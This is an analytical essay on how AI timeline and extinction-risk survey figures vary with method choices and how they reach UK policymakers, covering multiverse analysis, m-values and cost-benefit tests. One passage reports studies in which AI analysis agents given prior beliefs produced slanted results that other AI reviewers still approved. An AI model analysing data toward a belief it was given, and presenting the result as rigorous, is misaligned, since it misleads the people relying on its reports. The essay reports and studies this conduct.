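A multiverse analysis needs every combination of choices because the effect of one choice can depend on another. The median answer to the broad question is 5%. Asking specifically about loss of control multiplies the odds by 2.1, and using the mean instead of the median multiplies them by 3.7. Making both changes gives 19.4%, which is 4.6 times the original odds, rather than the 7.8 times expected from multiplying the separate effects.

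The effect of the wording depends on whether the mean or the median is reported. The wording multiplied the odds for the mean by only 1.2, but the median moved from one round number to the next. Testing the wording on medians alone would therefore exaggerate its importance, while using only means would miss the change that produced the best-known headlines.

Grace and colleagues already report one result that resembles a multiverse analysis. Their abstract gives the share of respondents who answered 10% or more as a range across all four versions of the question, from 37.8% to 51.4%. This range covers only one way of summarising the answers, and it mixes questions with different causes and time limits, but it is still more informative than any of the four shares alone.

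### How much of the spread each choice explains

A variance decomposition gives each choice a share of the total spread. The four HLMI waits that use a single format are 17, 20, 34 and 40 years, with a mean of 27.75 years and a variance of 91.2. The two fixed-probabilities waits average 18.5 years and the two fixed-years waits average 37, each 9.25 years from the overall mean. Squaring 9.25 gives 85.6, so the format accounts for 85.6 / 91.2, or 94%, of the variance. By the same calculation, the averaging rule accounts for nearly 6% and the interaction for less than 1%.

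These shares depend on which options the analysis includes. Adding a more extreme averaging rule would raise the share for the choice of averaging rule without revealing anything new about the survey. Because each choice has only two options, the 94% is best read as a sign that work on question formats would narrow the range in the HLMI panel more than further argument about means and medians.

The same mathematics can show how much each source contributes to disagreement between people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how the US economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and how probable each scenario was. Two people who predict different growth rates might expect different progress in AI, or they might expect the same progress but disagree about its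 economic effects. With both sets of answers, the researchers could distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

Differences between the scenarios, with slow and moderate progress combined into one, accounted for less than 5% of the variance in the experts' forecasts of GDP growth in 2050. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for about 26%, and each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario for 69%. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounted for about half. Even if every expert agreed on how fast AI would advance, most of their disagreement about the economy would remain. Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts differed less between groups than within them.

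This analysis also depends on which forecasts were excluded. The researchers dropped between 10% and 30% of those from AI experts, depending on the outcome and year, and a different exclusion rule could have changed the shares.

The Forecasting Research Institute could apply the same method to catastrophe. In February 2026 it gave LEAP's panelists a shorter version of the economic survey, in which the median expert put the chance of rapid progress at 20%. A few months later the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. Matching each panelist's answers from the two surveys would show how much of their disagreement about risk comes from how fast they expect AI to progress and how much from how dangerous they expect it to be. The second survey would also need forecasts for moderate progress, since the median expert considered that scenario the most likely.

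### Is the published figure typical?

A multiverse also makes it possible to ask how unusual one published result is. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose a measure called the m-value, for "multiverse value". Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared set of sound analyses, all of the same data. The m-value of a published result t₀ is

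m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

A p-value compares a result with those the same analysis would give on other data that chance might have produced. The m-value instead compares the result with those of other analyses that someone might have run on the same data. If 2% of the analyses give a result at least as high as the published one, the m-value is twice that share, or 0.04.

Researchers rarely record all the analyses they could have run, so Miao and colleagues had AI agents generate them. Their test case was a study in which many human teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents produced more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 passed a review by other AI agents. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The choice that most affected the results was whether to measure the number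 of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving.

If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The m-value depends on the declared set of analyses, a weakness that Miao and colleagues acknowledge. If the five HLMI dates are weighted equally, the published 2047 is the middle one and its m-value is 1, the maximum. (The formula gives 1.2, because 2047 counts in both tails.) If an analyst considers only the fixed-years format sound, the set shrinks to 2057 and 2063. Neither is as early as 2047, so the m-value of 2047 drops to 0, even though the survey hasn't changed. A low m-value also can't show that a result is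 wrong, because the best analysis may be one that few people would think of running.

#### Analyses run by AI agents

Using agents makes both multiverse analysis and selective reporting easy. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration, the gap between the agents' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing beliefs. Every agent had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Across this and three other topics, 86% of the final reports passed the review, so a reader who saw only one of them would have had little reason to suspect it.

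Fixing the estimand beforehand doesn't ensure that analyses agree. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in 4,946 agent runs on three datasets, including the red-card data, and an AI auditor approved 3,303 of them. The approved runs still reached conflicting conclusions. Agents told to look for supporting evidence found the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Each estimand needs its own panel, but results can still vary widely within a panel.

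One safeguard is to choose the specifications before seeing any results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system that did this for 324 finance papers. One agent fixed the grid of alternatives before any agent estimated them, and no agent checked its own work. Another safeguard is to show which choices could overturn a finding. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which covers ten papers, includes charts that show which option each specification used for the three choices that most often overturned a finding.

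A fixed list can also leave out choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a finding by Bertran and colleagues that about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered from agents' analyses didn't fit their list of expected choices. At least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. For AI forecasts, it would be sensible to let agents or rival analysts propose choices, then close the list before calculating any dates.

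### A full multiverse of ESPAI

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of AI forecasts. Adamczewski's reanalysis comes closest. It shows the effect of varying each of four choices (the event, the curve, the loss function and the averaging rule), but it doesn't combine them all in one specification curve. It ends by recommending one set of choices.

The open code and data would make the remaining work fairly small. The package offers 11 ways to fit the answers, and two averaging rules clearly meet the three conditions, the mean and the median of the probabilities. (The median of the years gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities, so including it would be redundant.) An analyst could use either question format alone or give both equal weight. Each event would then have

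11 × 2 × 3 = 66

specifications, with HLMI and FAOL in separate panels.

Analysts could reasonably disagree about which of the 66 specifications to include. Adamczewski considers squared error the wrong loss function for these data, and removing the three fits that use it would leave 48. Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. A published panel could let readers remove the specifications they reject and see whether the range changes.

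A full multiverse analysis probably wouldn't change much for HLMI. Since the choice of curve has little effect, the 66 dates should fall into six clusters, one for each combination of format and averaging rule. Five should lie near the dates already calculated, from 2040 to 2063. The sixth, the median of both formats together, should fall between the two single-format medians. The analysis would be more informative for FAOL, because the curves have to extend far beyond the fixed-years answers and nobody has published the range of 50% dates they produce.

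A multiverse analysis of the catastrophe questions requires no curve fitting, so it could be done in a spreadsheet. But it can vary only the choices for which someone has collected data. Every ESPAI respondent answered those questions in percentages, so no reanalysis can show how they would have answered in a "1 in X" format.

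## How should these figures be reported to policymakers?

Few ministers or legislators will look at a specification curve. They usually see an AI forecast as a single number in a speech, briefing or letter, with no room to explain the method. British parliamentary records from 2026 contain several examples of forecasts presented this way.

### Figures in speeches and briefings

On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey "a majority" of AI researchers had given at least a 10% chance to superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as human extinction (Hansard, 2026). That survey, ESPAI, asked three questions about such outcomes, and his claim fits at most one of them, the loss-of-control question behind the earlier "half of AI researchers" claims. None of the three mentioned superintelligence.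 The larger 2023 edition had also been out for two years, and Strasburger could have used it to make nearly the same point accurately. In that edition, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, answered 10% or more.

Three weeks earlier, the Lords had debated whether people might lose control of advanced AI. The House of Lords Library's briefing for members gave no probability or date, and warned only of "high uncertainty" about how likely such an event is and when it might happen. According to Westminster Brief, one peer in the debate quoted the 10–25% chance of AI destroying humanity given by the chief executive of Anthropic. Members therefore heard a number anyway, and the briefing gave them no other estimate to compare it with.

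Ministers have also avoided numbers. When Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence, Lord Leong replied that "some experts" believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard (2026), 3 February). That is true, but it would be true whether 2% or 90% of experts believed it. A more exact answer could cite ESPAI's 2023 data, in which about one in seven of the researchers who gave a probability for HLMI within ten years answered 50% or more, and the median answer was 10%.

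One researcher's guess can get more political attention than a survey. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited his comments in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that called for a multinational treaty (Gaydio). Burnham then faced questions in the Commons about the dangers of AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

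Longer documents can also misreport these figures. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues gave the correct date, 2116, and a correct reference, but mistakenly told US policymakers that the forecast event requires economic deployment. They did warn in a footnote that definitions and question formats can move the dates a long way. Language models drafted most of the report, and each of the four authors then checked every reference, but the error remained.

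Other writers leave out the later date. In the sample that Adamczewski checked, six of the seven works that gave an ESPAI date gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and none gave only the later one. If those six had each picked one of the two dates at random, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The writers' reasons may be innocent, since the HLMI question had more than twice as many respondents and its date comes first in the paper's abstract. But three of the six works have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and the earlier date makes that risk seem more urgent.

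### Should policymakers use extinction probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, would keep estimates of extinction risk from AI out of policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability alone isn't one. They describe three ways to support a probability. Insurers can use past accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will occur. Nobody has comparable cases or a comparable theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to use the third way, personal judgement, supported at best by a good record on other questions.

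Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a good record can't help, because nobody could tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never answers below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better one with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring and a trillion under squared error, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and each forecaster gets a different set of events.

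Most of that enormous number comes from giving the two forecasters different events, so that luck affects each score separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. Write ε for the 1% floor. Under logarithmic scoring, the better forecaster's average advantage per event is then about ε²/4, and the standard deviation of the difference is about ε/2. The number of events needed is

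N ≈ (1.645 × (ε/2) / (ε²/4))² ≈ 11/ε²,

or about 110,000, of which only some 1,100 would have true probabilities below 1%. Squared error gives a similar result. A tournament with a thousand rare-event questions would be difficult but not absurd. With a floor of one in a million, however, the same calculation calls for about 11 million rare events. So a record could expose someone who can't go below 1%, but it could never show who is right between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Their first argument is also untouched, because skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction.

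They also argue, less convincingly, that people with vague beliefs will answer near the top of their range under logarithmic scoring, because the penalty for answering 0% is infinite if the event happens. But the best answer under this rule is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or almost nothing should answer 5%, which is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

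Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that governments rely on guesses about a technology's benefits and harms whether they speed it up or regulate it. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey also disproved a common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

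The disagreement is largely about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasts might be too high and treat reasons the forecasts might be too low as outside their scope. Anyone who thinks that leaving AI development alone also needs a justification will reject that rule. One reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

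Grace's advice to policymakers is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it sounds. Grace wants them to treat the figures as rough and to respond with more careful analysis, not to act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They go too far in saying that policymakers should ignore survey averages. A survey is reasonable evidence of what a group of researchers believes, which a minister may well want to know, but it is misleading to treat it as a measured frequency. This limits Strasburger's comparison with aviation, where he told the Lords that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable. An aviation regulator can check a claimed risk against millions of flights, but nobody can check the 10% that way.

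### Words or numbers

Replacing unreliable numbers with words such as "unlikely" creates another problem, because people interpret the words differently. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe research in which people translated such phrases into percentages. For "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Interpretation also depends on the event, since most people took "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this as favourable, and the Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed.

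Vague categories also discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and four co-authors rounded each of 888,328 forecasts of world events to the middle of a wider category, then measured how much the average squared error grew. With three categories (low, medium and high), any forecast above 67% becomes 83%.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
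|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

Forecasts of AI extinction would lose a lot of information if they were grouped this way. With three categories, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI safety leaders' 25% would both become 17%, which would hide their disagreement. Even with the intelligence agencies' seven categories, 0.38% and 3% would both count as "remote".

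Adamczewski suggests rounding 2048 to 2050 and 2103 to 2100, which is sensible for anything so far ahead. The table doesn't justify reporting a year as exact as 2047. The ordinary forecaster loses almost no accuracy by using seven well-chosen categories, and the average forecast in the study concerned an event less than three months away.

People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would put the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower.

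Some advice needs no probability. For example, in November 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A minister can ask which methods, which tests and what proof would be enough. But a briefing that includes a forecast should give enough detail for readers to see what the number refers to.

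### A short reporting form

Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to its 50% year, and instead saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. Putting the word beside the number guards against both kinds of misreading. A shorter version, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between those years, works less well because it leaves out the 20% chance that this happens earlier and the 20% chance that it happens later or never.

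Both sentences are based on the pooled HLMI and FAOL answers, but they leave out the question format, who replied and how old the answers are. The form below, which covers one date and one risk from ESPAI, has fields for these details.

| | Date: HLMI | Risk: catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact event | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Assumes no major disruption to science | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
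| Question as asked | Half gave the years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | One probability, in percent, with no time limit |
| Who answered | 1,714 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of some 20,000 people invited took the survey | 1,321 people from the same survey |
| Two points on the curve | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 | Median of 5% within 100 years, and 5% with no limit |
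| Spread of respondents | For the middle 70%, even odds between 2030 and 2073 | Middle half 19 percentage points wide, probably 1% to 20% |
| Range over defensible specifications | Even odds between 2040 and 2063 | 5% (median) to 16% (mean) |
| Choice that moves it most | Question format, by 17–20 years. Asking about every occupation instead gives 2093–2116 | Median or mean. Nobody has tested another answer scale on researchers |
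| Date of the data | October 2023. A 2024 edition exists | October 2023. A 2024 edition exists |

The row showing the spread of respondents should cover the middle half in both columns. Adamczewski charts the middle half for HLMI but gives exact figures only for the middle 70%, and those come from the fixed-probabilities format. Anyone could calculate exact figures for the middle half from the open data.

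Reports should show disagreement among researchers separately from the range produced by different specifications. The years by which individual researchers give HLMI even odds span 43 years, while changing the question format and the averaging rule moves the combined date by 23 years. Experts would therefore still disagree by decades even if the questionnaire were perfect.

A speech has no room for a table, but it can summarize each set of figures in a sentence. The sentence on timelines could be "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines could do every task by a date between 2040 and the early 2060s, depending on the method, but put the automation of every occupation after 2090." The sentence on risk could be "The typical researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable at 5%, and the average answer was 16%."

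The form for Hubinger's figure would list the death of all humans as the event, ten years as the time limit and September 2026 as the date. It would also show that one person answered and that nobody else was asked the same question. The remaining lines would be blank. Hubinger may still be right, but a prime minister who saw the blanks would know how little support the number had.

### Objections to publishing a range

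A range lets advocates quote whichever date suits them, 2040 to argue for urgency or 2116 to argue for delay, but the six works that gave only the HLMI date suggest that they already do this. If a report prints both dates in the same sentence, a selective writer at least has to cut part of it, and any reader who checks the source will notice. Setting the list of specifications in advance also stops the analyst from being selective.

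A range can mislead if nobody explains what varies within it. Strasburger also told the Lords that reviews suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. The two figures could reflect different people, different definitions of catastrophe or different ways of averaging. A listener can't tell which, and would naturally take the range as a margin of error.

Another worry is that officials who read "2040 to 2063, or perhaps 2116" will do nothing. Sarma and colleagues reply that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They advise governments to plan for several AI futures and to decide beforehand what evidence would make them switch plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. A ministry with triggers like these doesn't have to choose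 between 2040 and 2063 today, but it does need to check the indicators often. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews would be too slow if change comes in the late 2020s.

The objection that a wide range can hide a real change is partly right. The most reliable finding in ESPAI's timeline data is that forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a reader who sees only the latest range will miss it. Comparing editions under the same specification shows this shift, since the wait for HLMI shortened by the same amount in both question formats. A ministry that receives the form every year should get the previous year's range next to the new one.

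### Testing a decision against the whole range

An official doesn't always need to know which figure is right, because all of them may support the same decision. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This treats the reduction as 0.1 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38% but less than a hundredth of ESPAI's mean of 16.2%. A safeguard is more likely to remove a share of the risk than a fixed amount, so the number of lives it saves depends on how large the risk is.

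Consider two invented policies. A research programme costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk. A long international halt on building the most capable systems costs $10 trillion and removes half of it. Governments are willing to pay $2 million to prevent one death, so the programme has to prevent 500 deaths to be worth its cost, and the halt 5 million. If p is the probability of catastrophe and r is the share of the risk that a policy removes, the expected number of deaths prevented is

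p × r × 8.2 billion.

The table counts disempowerment as if it were extinction.

| Probability of catastrophe | Source | Deaths prevented by the programme | Deaths prevented by the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | XPT, public answering in odds | 3 | 140 |
| 0.088% | XPT, top fifth of superforecasters | 72,000 | 3.6 million |
| 0.38% | XPT, all superforecasters | 310,000 | 16 million |
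| 5% | ESPAI, median | 4.1 million | 205 million |
| 16.2% | ESPAI, mean | 13 million | 660 million |

The programme is worth its cost in every row except the first. An official deciding whether to fund it can ignore the dispute between the median and the mean, and even the dispute between researchers and superforecasters. But when billions of lives are at stake, almost any cheap measure looks worth its cost by this kind of calculation, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust it. The official should also compare the programme with other ways to reduce the same risk, because it may not be the best use of $1 billion.

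The halt is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 0.12%. One of the two superforecaster figures is above that threshold and the other is below it, so the choice between them affects this decision. Choosing between 5% and 16.2% still makes no difference, because both are above the threshold.

The value of r matters at least as much. At a 5% risk, the halt would be worthwhile even if it removed only about 1.2% of the danger instead of half. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. If they are right, r is negative and the halt isn't worthwhile in any row, and it falls further short as the probability of catastrophe rises. None of the surveys in the table measured r. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change it. They recommend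 asking forecasters what they expect under each policy. For the halt, forecasters would give one probability of catastrophe with it and another without it.
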